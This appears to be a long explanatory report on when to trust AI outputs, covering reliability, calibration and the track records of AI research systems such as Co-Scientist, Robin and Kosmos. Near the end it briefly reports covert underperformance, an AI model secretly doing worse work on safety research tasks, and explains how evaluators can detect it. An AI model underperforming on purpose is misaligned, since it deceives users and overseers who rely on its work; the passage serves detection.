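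The best argument for transparency as a guide to truth is that a system can give right answers for wrong reasons. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a detector trained to find Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The infected and uninfected images came from different collections, which differed in how much space they showed above the patients' shoulders. The detector learned to use that space and performed excellently in tests, and more test images from the same two collections would not have revealed the problem. Researchers exposed this kind of fault with software that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the answer. They then combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and performance got worse.

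Reliabilists can answer that seeing how a system works does not establish that its output is correct. A detector might use only the lung region and still misread it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes the model, from the grounds for believing the model's output, which are the model's record of tracking the phenomenon.

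Inspection can also raise false alarms. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. An explanation of its answer would reasonably highlight y, yet the program is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1.

The X-ray case suggests how inspection and testing fit together. The researchers formed a suspicion through inspection, then tested it with altered images. A manager who can see an agent's working should likewise use it to find the cases where the agent is most likely to fail. If nobody can see the working, a record of varied tests can still justify some reliance, but the tests have to include cases where the obvious shortcuts give wrong answers.

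### Whether a reliable system can be unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is usually right and argues that this is not enough. The argument depends on a technical sense of "safe". An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, and a belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. The argument runs as follows:

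1. Trusting a source of information involves relying on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if its outputs are safely true.
3. Knowledge also requires a safe basis.
4. The outputs of generative AI, though usually true, could easily have been false.
5. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and nobody gains knowledge just by trusting it.

Pritchard supports the third premise with a lottery example. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but she does not know that it has lost. She would know after reading the result in a respected newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more often than a given ticket wins. Some philosophers hold that knowledge can include luck, but the example still shows that a high probability of being right may not amount to knowledge.

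The second premise is weaker, because people often rely sensibly on things they do not know. The ticket holder can plan next month's budget on the assumption that she has lost. Pritchard points out that she would be appalled if a friend tore up the ticket because of the odds. But weighing gains and losses already explains her reaction, since she loses nothing by keeping the ticket and tearing it up could lose her a fortune.

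Pritchard's other example, a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump, does not separate safety from reliability. Nobody would trust this parachute, but the one percent chance of death is enough to explain why. Pritchard says that jumpers carry a second chute so that failure could not easily happen, not because the first has low reliability. But if the two chutes fail independently, the second also cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

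To support the fourth premise, Pritchard cites hallucinations, such as references to sources that do not exist. Pritchard argues that these reveal "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system imitates expert answers without any concern for truth. Pritchard also notes that tiny changes to an image's pixels can produce a wildly wrong description. Vandenburgh had already argued that such tricks do not make a system unsafe unless somebody is likely to use them. Similarly, a person can know that an animal is a zebra even though a prankster could have painted a mule to look like one.

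Kelly and colleagues repeated each question and varied it slightly, which gives a rough test of how easily a right answer could have been wrong. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on all four runs of all four variants. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors. The questions also had definite answers, unlike a request to explain a fall in sales.

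These results give Pritchard some support, but they also suggest that safety and reliability are closely linked. One model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all four runs right on 93.8 percent of individual questions. If its failures on the variants were independent, it would pass a whole group

0.938⁴ ≈ 0.774

or 77.4 percent of the time. The actual figure was 80.5 percent. Most of what looks like fragility here is a small error rate given sixteen chances to show itself. People are fragile by this standard too: the volunteers who tried the original version of each question were right 90.8 percent of the time. Pritchard would answer that human experts at least aim at the truth. That may be so, but safety as Pritchard defines it depends on how easily errors occur, whatever their cause.

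The fourth premise therefore holds only for some systems and tasks. Pritchard's practical conclusion is also more modest than the paper's title. A person can gain knowledge from an AI system's output by checking it against independent sources. The argument only rules out believing something just because the system produced it.

### Building checks into the workflow

Rathkopf agrees that generative models will always produce some hallucinations, because their possible outputs far outnumber any set of training examples. A protein chain of 100 amino acids, for instance, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Discarding every output that differs from the training data would discard the discoveries along with the hallucinations.

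Rathkopf instead singles out "corrosive hallucinations", errors that change what scientists conclude, serve no purpose as deliberate simplifications, and occur where nobody has a method of anticipating them. Once researchers can anticipate an error, it is no longer corrosive, even if the model keeps making it.

The first case is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of molecules. Its developers warned that it can invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Its training data include structures that scientists determined by X-ray crystallography and other laboratory methods, so established theory had already shaped that data. The system also gives each small region of a structure a confidence score. The part of the network that produces the score learned how far predictions tend to be from the truth by comparing them with experimentally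 determined structures. A biologist can ignore the low-scoring regions, and the high-scoring ones have matched later experiments well.

GenCast is a weather model trained on a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with physical simulation. It produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and forecasters treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In tests, the spread among its forecasts was close to the size of its errors.

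The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that this matters less than it seems, because AI is a tool for discovery and later experiments justify its results. Rathkopf answers that people act on GenCast's forecasts before the weather arrives. Backcountry skiers already use them to plan their days, which makes sense only if a forecast has some justification in advance.

That answer is convincing for weather but harder to apply to sales. AlphaFold's confidence score depends on a large archive of known structures, and no comparable archive of correctly explained sales figures exists. The manager could copy GenCast by running the agent twenty times and checking whether its answers differ. This would expose random errors, but not errors that recur on every run. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, roughly half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Rathkopf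 takes no position on whether general-purpose models can become as reliable as these specialized ones.

### Reasons to pursue and reasons to accept

A predicted protein structure can prompt a biologist to run an experiment, or the biologist can use it as a premise in further reasoning without running one. Philosophers of science distinguish between a reason to pursue an idea and a reason to accept it. Under the threshold formula given earlier, an idea that is probably false can still be worth pursuing if testing it takes few resources. Accepting the idea means treating it as true, which requires evidence that it is true.

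It isn't obvious whether an AI system's output can be such evidence. Suppose a system trained on scans of thousands of ancient pots reconstructs the missing half of a broken one. If the reconstruction is evidence, an archaeologist can use it to argue that the pot came from a distant region and that this region traded with the one where the pot was found. If it is only a hypothesis, she first needs evidence that the reconstruction is correct.

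Skeptics say that a computer only draws out what its data and assumptions already contain. The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position on simulations that also suits this case. She holds that a result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. An archaeologist who cannot examine thousands of scans learns from the reconstruction that the scans probably support a certain shape. A bolder view is that the system may find patterns no person could extract, and so produce evidence new even to experts who have all the scans.

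In probability theory, an output is evidence for a hypothesis if the system is more likely to produce it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the competitor caused the fall, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that the agent names a new competitor as the cause in 60 percent of cases where this is true and in 50 percent of cases where it is false. Its report then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability only from 20 to 23 percent. If the second rate were 10 percent, the same report would multiply the odds by 6 and raise the probability to 60 percent. If the manager's 20 percent already takes account of the sales figures that the agent used, these rates must come from cases with similar figures. Otherwise the manager counts the same figures twice.

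A probability of 23 percent is below the one-third threshold in the earlier example, so the manager should not cut prices. But a customer survey that settled the question would be worth up to 0.23 × £30,000 = £6,900, so a £200 survey is worth buying even if it is far from conclusive. The report has given the manager enough reason to investigate the explanation, though not to accept it.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on the study of expertise to reach a similar position, that people should weigh an AI system's output together with all their other evidence. The calculation above does this, since it includes the manager's 20 percent. Lange rejects, for AI systems, the view of some philosophers that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons.

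Durán's example of a drug for Covid-19 includes both kinds of reason. BenevolentAI, a system that links drugs, genes and diseases, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other scientists objected that it might weaken patients' defenses against viruses, but further laboratory tests supported the proposal. Durán argues from this case that a system's reliability depends partly on such debate. It is at least as natural to say that the system gave researchers a well-grounded reason to test baricitinib, and that the tests gave them the reason to accept it.

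### Choosing the reference class

All of these grounds depend on how often a system is right, which depends on how one describes its task. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Vandenburgh gives the example of a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It works well in a hospital with almost no SARS patients. In a hospital with many, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. The same act can be described as "diagnosing Covid from X-rays" or "diagnosing Covid from X-rays in this hospital", and the detector's reliability differs between the two.

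Real systems vary in the same way. Durán says IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, may have been only locally reliable. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83 percent of the question groups on math and algorithms and 62 percent of those that required reading an image.

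Suppose the regional manager and the shop owner have no evidence except the agent's record, and somebody has checked 200 of the agent's earlier statements. The figures below are invented, and each class is part of the one above it.

| Reference class | Correct | Rate | 95 percent interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74 to 85% |
| Causal explanations | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46 to 72% |
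| Explanations of a regional fall in sales | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26 to 66% |
| Explanations that blame a new competitor for such a fall | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38 to 96% |

The manager should cut prices at any probability above 33 percent, and all four rates are above that. The owner's threshold is 57 percent, so she should cut prices if she uses the first, second or fourth row, and leave them alone if she uses the third.

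Reliabilism does not determine which row is correct. The first is clearly a poor choice because easier kinds of statement raise the overall rate, as in the Kosmos audit. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. The fourth row might reflect a real difference, since a shop opening is a dated event with local effects, or it might reflect chance. If competitor explanations were no more likely to be right than the other explanations of regional falls, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that at least four of those five would be right.

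Statisticians often compromise by blending a small class with a larger one. If the owner counts the 45 percent rate as if it were ten extra cases, her estimate is

(4 + 0.45 × 10) / (5 + 10) ≈ 0.57

which is almost exactly her threshold. The weight of ten is her own choice. A weight of five would give 62.5 percent and tell her to cut prices, and a weight of twenty would give 52 percent and tell her not to. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that justifying a model concerns its use across a whole population, whereas the owner has one shop. She would do better to look for evidence among her own customers.

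## Measuring how often a system's hypotheses prove true

The shop owner's estimates all came from a record of 200 checked statements. When someone compiles such a record, small decisions about what to count can make the same system look good or bad.

### Building a track record

Suppose the agent writes in April that the new competitor will keep drawing customers away from the northern shops. By August, northern sales are down 2 percent, but the shop nearest the competitor has sold well. The manager could score the statement either way. To prevent this, the manager should write down in April what will count as success, for example that by the end of July sales will have fallen further in the three shops closest to the competitor than in the other northern shops. The manager should also record the date and the agent's version. Ideally, somebody who hasn't seen the prediction should work out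 the result.

The record should include every hypothesis the agent produces, even those nobody followed up. An agent that offers twenty explanations for each fall in sales will often include a correct one, and a manager who remembers only that one will overrate the agent. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) therefore reports, for each system it compares, how many hypotheses were generated and how many passed a statistical test on held-back data. At the usual 5 percent threshold, one in twenty worthless hypotheses should pass by luck, so the paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests, the threshold becomes 0.25 percent, which keeps the chance of even one lucky pass below 5 percent.

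A complete count can still support two very different headlines. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) tested a system that reads scientific literature as it develops and proposes research directions. The system produced about 17 hypotheses on each of 50 topics. Only 5.8 percent were hits, but 36 of the 50 topics, or 72 percent, had at least one. The paper argues that the second figure matters more to a researcher who is choosing between several areas. That's fair if the researcher has time to look into all 17 ideas. But most of the 72 percent comes from volume, since 17 independent guesses with a 5.8 percent chance each would include at least one hit

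1 − 0.942¹⁷ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent of the time.

A success rate also needs a baseline. If late deliveries cause 45 percent of regional sales declines, a rule that always gives late deliveries as the cause will be right 45 percent of the time, and an agent with the same score is no more accurate than that rule. Depending on the task, the baseline might be a simple rule, a random choice, a cheaper system or an expert working alone.

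Finally, the system must not have access to the answers. A language model may have read an experiment's result during training, or may find it with a web search. Evaluators can avoid this by using unpublished results, or events later than anything the system has read. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* scored its hypotheses against later papers, but it counted a hypothesis as a hit if a later paper pursued the same direction, even if the hypothesis proved false. True hypotheses that nobody pursued counted as misses. Laboratory experiments are a better test, and two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 have been tested this way.

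### Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google DeepMind system in which several agents, all based on the Gemini model, propose and criticize scientific hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains how it works. A scientist states a research goal, and a supervisor agent breaks it into steps for the others:

- The generation agent proposes hypotheses based on the literature, and the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers more ground.
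- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. The ranking agent sets hypotheses against each other in simulated debates and rates them with the Elo system used for chess players.
- The evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, which then go through the process again. The meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal.

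Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. A high rating still means only that a hypothesis did well in debates among AI agents, so the laboratory results matter more.

In one test, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and experts selected the most promising proposals. The researchers tested five drugs in the laboratory, and three were active against the cancer, according to *Eye on AI* (2026), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research.

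Five drugs is a very small sample, and the 95 percent Wilson interval for three successes runs from 23 to 88 percent. The result also depends on the experts, who discarded the proposals they thought weak, so anyone testing Co-Scientist's proposals without such experts should expect a lower rate. To credit the system, one would also need to know how many drugs would have worked if the same experts had picked five unaided.

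*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a small comparison of this kind. The researchers asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, contribute to liver fibrosis, or scarring. Co-Scientist suggested blocking any of three types of protein, and one of the researchers chose two other targets from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells.

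Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. A drug against the third did not, and it was toxic. Neither of the scientist's choices worked. The result favors Co-Scientist, but two of the five targets worked, and if it had been pure chance which two, both would have been Co-Scientist's

(3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.30

or 30 percent of the time. The comparison also involved only one scientist.

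The score also depends on whether drugs or targets are counted. The researchers tested three drugs against one of the successful targets and one drug against each of the other two targets. Four of the five drugs worked (80 percent), as did two of the three targets (67 percent). The lower figure is the better measure of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, because the system proposed targets and the three drugs all tested the same one.

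One of the scientist's failures raises doubt about the test. The scientist had chosen the protein EZH2 partly because drugs that block it had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mice. Those drugs may help mice but not people, or the organoids may have missed a real effect. A cell experiment can't show which explanation is right, but the record still has to list EZH2 as a failure.

### Robin

FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, built Robin to cover more of the research cycle, including the analysis of results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe its use on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it. The top-ranked mechanism involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and digests debris, a process called phagocytosis.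 Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs or other compounds, and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model.

The researchers tested the top five treatments from this ranking on a standard line of retinal cells. Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose a second round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

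If Y-27632 and ripasudil were the only successes, the rate was 2 out of 15, or 13 percent, but the number of candidates tested is uncertain. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, the announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), reports that the first round tested ten candidates, not five. The preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues lists doses for 21 compounds. The researchers combined two of them, so the list describes 20 treatments, which fits the announcement better and would lower the rate to 10 percent. In any case, the two successes are closer to one good idea than to two, because both drugs block ROCK and the first result led Robin to the second.

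When the researchers looked into why Robin had suggested Y-27632, they found that its literature search had included a paper showing that the compound improves phagocytosis in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect this finding with dry macular degeneration. That connection is useful, but the earlier finding made the cell experiment an easier test than it looks.

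The size of ripasudil's effect is also uncertain. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis over untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same data showed a 1.75-fold increase. The gap is puzzling because Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, apart from a background correction that made little difference. Both analyses support the hypothesis, but the gap is a good reason for someone other than the system to score its hypotheses.

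A treatment for macular degeneration would have to slow the loss of sight over years. In the experiment, cells spent an hour with each drug and three more with fluorescent beads, and the researchers measured how many beads the cells had taken in. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to the debris in a real eye, but the beads were easier to obtain. Ripasudil may also have outperformed Y-27632 because its dose was five times as high. The researchers say a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

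Rodriques and colleagues added in May 2026 that the published version includes tests on stem cells taken from the human retinal layer, which makes the evidence somewhat more relevant to the eye. Doctors also know something about ripasudil's safety in the eye because it is used to treat glaucoma. But nobody has shown that increasing phagocytosis preserves sight, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The leukemia drugs are at a similar stage. The liver study is less like treating patients in one respect, because the researchers added each drug at the same time as the protein that triggers scarring, whereas most patients have scars before they start treatment. Guan and colleagues point out that many drugs for liver fibrosis did well in early studies and then proved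 unsafe or ineffective in people.

These successes show that the systems can produce hypotheses worth testing, but they are much weaker evidence about how often a typical hypothesis is right. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal", and recommends that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

### Three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology

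In the Kosmos audit described earlier, experts judged whether each interpretation was a reasonable inference. Nusrat and Nusrat, working outside the company, applied a harder test to three of Kosmos's hypotheses about the effects of radiation. For each hypothesis, they ran a null simulation, which repeats the analysis thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of those Kosmos named. If random genes often do as well, the original result is not evidence that Kosmos chose the right ones.

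The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA damage response genes before irradiation would react more strongly afterwards, as measured by genes that the protein p53 controls. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, opposite to the predicted direction. About 76 percent of 10,000 random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but with only four cell lines, "unsupported" would be more accurate. Four items can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve, and no result could have reached the 5 percent threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

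The second hypothesis named two genes whose activity before irradiation would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to it. Across 16 cell lines, OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the part of the response it was supposed to predict, and 34 percent of random genes had a correlation at least as strong. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with a different part, and only 0.39 percent of random genes had one that strong. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

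This is a good result for Kosmos, but the simulation doesn't fully account for how Kosmos found the gene. It compares CDO1 with a gene picked at random, whereas Kosmos analyzed the same data before proposing CDO1. If the dataset covered all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, about 78 would correlate as strongly as CDO1, and a system that searched for strong correlations would probably find one of them. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which makes its choice more credible. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets, and a test on new cell lines would be much more convincing.

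The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment. In data from 248 patients, the score had a concordance index of 0.613, which measures how often, in a pair of patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. Guessing gives 0.5. Only 1.7 percent of random 12-gene scores did as well. The hazard ratio, which measures how steeply the risk of relapse rises with the score, was 2.46. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a score unrelated to relapse would produce such a result 0.7 percent of the time. But 37 percent of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Many sets of genes partly reflect how fast a tumor's cells divide, which alone helps predict relapse. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis uncertain.

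The p-value for the hazard ratio depends heavily on the comparison. The ordinary test checked whether the 12 genes had any relationship to the outcome, while the simulation compared them with other genes. A researcher who wants to know whether these particular genes are special needs the p-value from the simulation.

One of the three hypotheses succeeded, or one of four if OGT and CDO1 count separately. Three or four hypotheses are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the method costs little because it needs only public data and a computer.

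### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmarks allow larger samples because their makers already know the answers. TruthHypo, an early benchmark, tested whether language models could generate true biomedical hypotheses, and they struggled to. A companion tool scores how well a model's reasoning is grounded in existing knowledge. These scores helped identify the true hypotheses, but filtering by them will probably favor ideas close to what scientists already know. The models tested predate the current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

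A newer benchmark, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), gives AI systems scientific observations and scores the mechanisms they propose to explain them. It compares specialized "AI scientist" systems, which follow a fixed research workflow, with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a shared set of 40 tasks, a specialized system called AutoDiscovery had an accuracy of 27.5 percent on easy tasks and 27.1 percent on hard ones, while Codex scored 47.1 and 35.8 percent. In a separate comparison, another specialized system, AI-Scientist-v2, scored 59.2 and 43.8 percent, and Codex again scored higher.

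A general agent outperformed AI-Scientist-v2 without using its workflow, so AI-Scientist-v2's figures alone don't show that the workflow was responsible for its success. The ranking also depends on the measure. On hard tasks, AutoDiscovery gave the correct answer a higher probability than Codex did, despite being less accurate.

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't transfer directly to open research. Benchmark makers choose problems with known answers, while a scientist may be studying observations that nobody can yet explain. The share of true hypotheses could be much lower in open research, in which case a hypothesis that passes the same test is less likely to be true.

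### How many positive results are true

Suppose a system generates 1,000 hypotheses about drugs for a disease, and 2 percent of them are true (the base rate). A laboratory tests all of them with a cell assay that detects 80 percent of the true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones. The assay passes 16 of the 20 true hypotheses and 49 of the 980 false ones. Of the 65 hypotheses that pass, 16 are true, or about 25 percent.

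With b for the base rate, s for the share of true hypotheses that the test detects and f for the share of false ones that it passes, the formula is

share of positives that are true = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

A test's false-positive rate is the share of false hypotheses that pass it, so a 5 percent rate does not mean that 95 percent of positive results are true, as people often assume. If false hypotheses are 49 times as common as true ones, 5 percent of them will outnumber the true positives. The table shows how the share of positive results that are true changes with the base rate, assuming the test detects 80 percent of true hypotheses.

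| Base rate | True positives if 5% of false hypotheses pass | True positives if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% of positives | 29% of positives |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Researchers can raise the share of positive results that are true without using a better test. One way is to raise the base rate by discarding weak hypotheses before testing, as the experts did with Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs. If their selection raised the share of true hypotheses from 2 to 20 percent, 80 percent of positive results would be true. Another way is to test the positives again. In the example, a second test of the same quality would pass about 13 of the 16 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so about 84 percent of the hypotheses that passed both tests would be true. This works only if the second test has different sources of error. A drug that gives a false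 positive because of a quirk of one cell line will probably do so again in the same cell line.

The formula also affects how one should read a search that ends in a single success. If 15 useless drugs each have a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

or 54 percent of the time. Robin's result is more credible than that, because earlier research already supported Y-27632 and a second drug that blocks the same enzyme also worked. A hit with no such support would deserve much more suspicion.

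In practice, people rarely know the base rate. The way to estimate it is to test a random sample of everything the system produced, including the hypotheses that looked unpromising. If a share q of the sample passes, then

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if 8 out of 100 candidates pass the assay above, the estimated base rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 percent. This estimate is rough, since the Wilson interval for 8 out of 100 is 4 to 15 percent, which allows a base rate anywhere from zero to 13 percent. Laboratories understandably prefer to spend their money testing the best candidates, but those results can't be used to estimate how good the rest were.

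### When a record stops applying

A track record describes a particular version of a system. According to Nature Asia, the published Co-Scientist uses Gemini 2.0, while Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. These models are now old, and a scientist who runs either system on a newer one may well get better hypotheses, but the laboratory results came from the older models. Changing the instructions, the search tools or the people who select hypotheses can also alter the success rate.

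The usual remedy is to keep a set of questions with known answers and give it to each new version. An evaluator needs about 290 questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number, because the evaluator can look at only the questions on which their results differ. The questions have to stay private, because a later model trained on the answers will do well regardless of its ability.

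A system's track record in one field may not hold in another. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin generate hypotheses for ten more diseases, which shows that it can produce them but not that they are true. Robin's success with macular degeneration depended on a published paper that linked a compound to the right process and on a quick cell test for that process, and many diseases lack one or both.

A system can also do worse work on some subjects without telling its users, as OpenAI reported of one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). An overall success rate can hide such a gap. If a system is right 80 percent of the time on nine-tenths of its questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest, its overall rate is still 76 percent. To find the gap, an evaluator has to score each subject separately and include pairs of equally difficult tasks on different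 subjects.

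## Reading the confidence the system reports

A track record gives one success rate for a group of claims, but an AI system can also attach a confidence to each claim. For example, the sales agent writes that it is 90 percent confident that the competitor caused the fall. If these figures were reliable, the shop owner could compare them directly with her threshold of 57 percent, without choosing a reference class.

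The owner would first need to know what the figure refers to. A "90 percent" at the end of the agent's report might be its confidence that sales really fell, that the competitor caused the fall, or that a price cut is the best response. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) argues that confidence in scientific decisions needs to refer to something clear, such as whether the chosen action is correct. She should therefore ask for a separate figure for each claim.

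### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain, about 20 percent of the days when she forecasts 20 percent, and so on.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

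Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent makes 100 causal claims, states 90 percent for each, and 60 are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is

(60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33

If the agent had stated 60 percent each time, it would have scored

(60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24

In general, if a share q of the claims is true and the agent states p for all of them, the score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part is 0.24 here, whatever the agent states. The second part is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.3² = 0.09. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Forecasting contests use this rule or similar ones for that reason.

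An agent that states 60 percent for every claim is perfectly calibrated in this example, but its confidence doesn't help tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a second agent states 90 percent for 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30 percent for the other 50, of which 15 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.15. At her earlier stakes (a £30,000 gain or the equivalent of a £40,000 loss), the shop owner would act on all 100 of the first agent's claims and gain an average of £2,000 per claim. With the second agent, she would act only on the 50 claims stated at 90 percent and gain an average of £11,500 per claim across all 100.

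### Drawing up a calibration table

To check an agent's calibration, the manager takes past claims with known outcomes, groups them by the confidence the agent stated at the time, and calculates the share of each group that proved correct. The table shows the results for the 200 checked statements in the earlier example, with invented confidence figures.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | 95 percent interval (Wilson) |
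|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 43 to 82% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63 to 84% |
| 90% | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 73 to 89% |
| 99% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 77 to 96% |

This agent's confidence is informative, because the share of correct claims rises from row to row. But its highest confidence is too high. When it reported 99 percent, one claim in ten was wrong instead of one in a hundred. The manager can correct for this by reading the next "99 percent" as about 90. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

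Researchers often reduce such a table to one number. The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share correct, here 85.8 − 80 = 5.8 percentage points of overconfidence. The expected calibration error averages the size of the gap in each row, weighted by the number of claims, and comes to 6.8 points. It is larger because the underconfidence in the first row no longer cancels out some of the overconfidence in the others. When stated confidence can take any value, researchers usually sort it into ten equal ranges. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score because the expected calibration error depends on how many ranges are used.

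One table for all claims can also mislead. In this record, only 60 percent of the causal explanations were correct. If the agent stated 90 percent confidence for most of them, that figure is much less reliable for causal explanations than the table suggests. A separate table for causal explanations would be fairer, but it would have only 50 claims to spread over four rows.

### Predicting the results of experiments

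In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested models' confidence in predicting the results of experiments without running them, a task close to real research. They took 405 questions from studies in physics, chemistry and biology that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have seen them in training. Each question described the experiment and the measurements and asked for the outcome. In one study, chemists used palladium particles to release hydrogen from a solution, and the question asked what X-ray measurements would show about the role of palladium oxide. The oxide quickly turned into metal, so it was not the active catalyst. About 40 percent of the questions were multiple choice, 32 percent asked for a written prediction and 28 percent asked for a number. The researchers switched off web search so that the models could not look up the papers.

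They tested 15 models:

- OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- DeepSeek v3

Human experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own fields. On a scale from 1 to 5, models and experts also rated their confidence, the difficulty of the question, and how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment.

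Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 25 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 15 percent. The experts got about 20 percent right. These scores are low, given that guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options, and getting everything else wrong would give 10 to 13 percent.

Only the experts' ratings tracked their accuracy. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on results they considered impossible to predict and about 80 percent on those they considered very predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever confidence or feasibility they reported. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 4.42 out of 5, although three in four of its answers were wrong.

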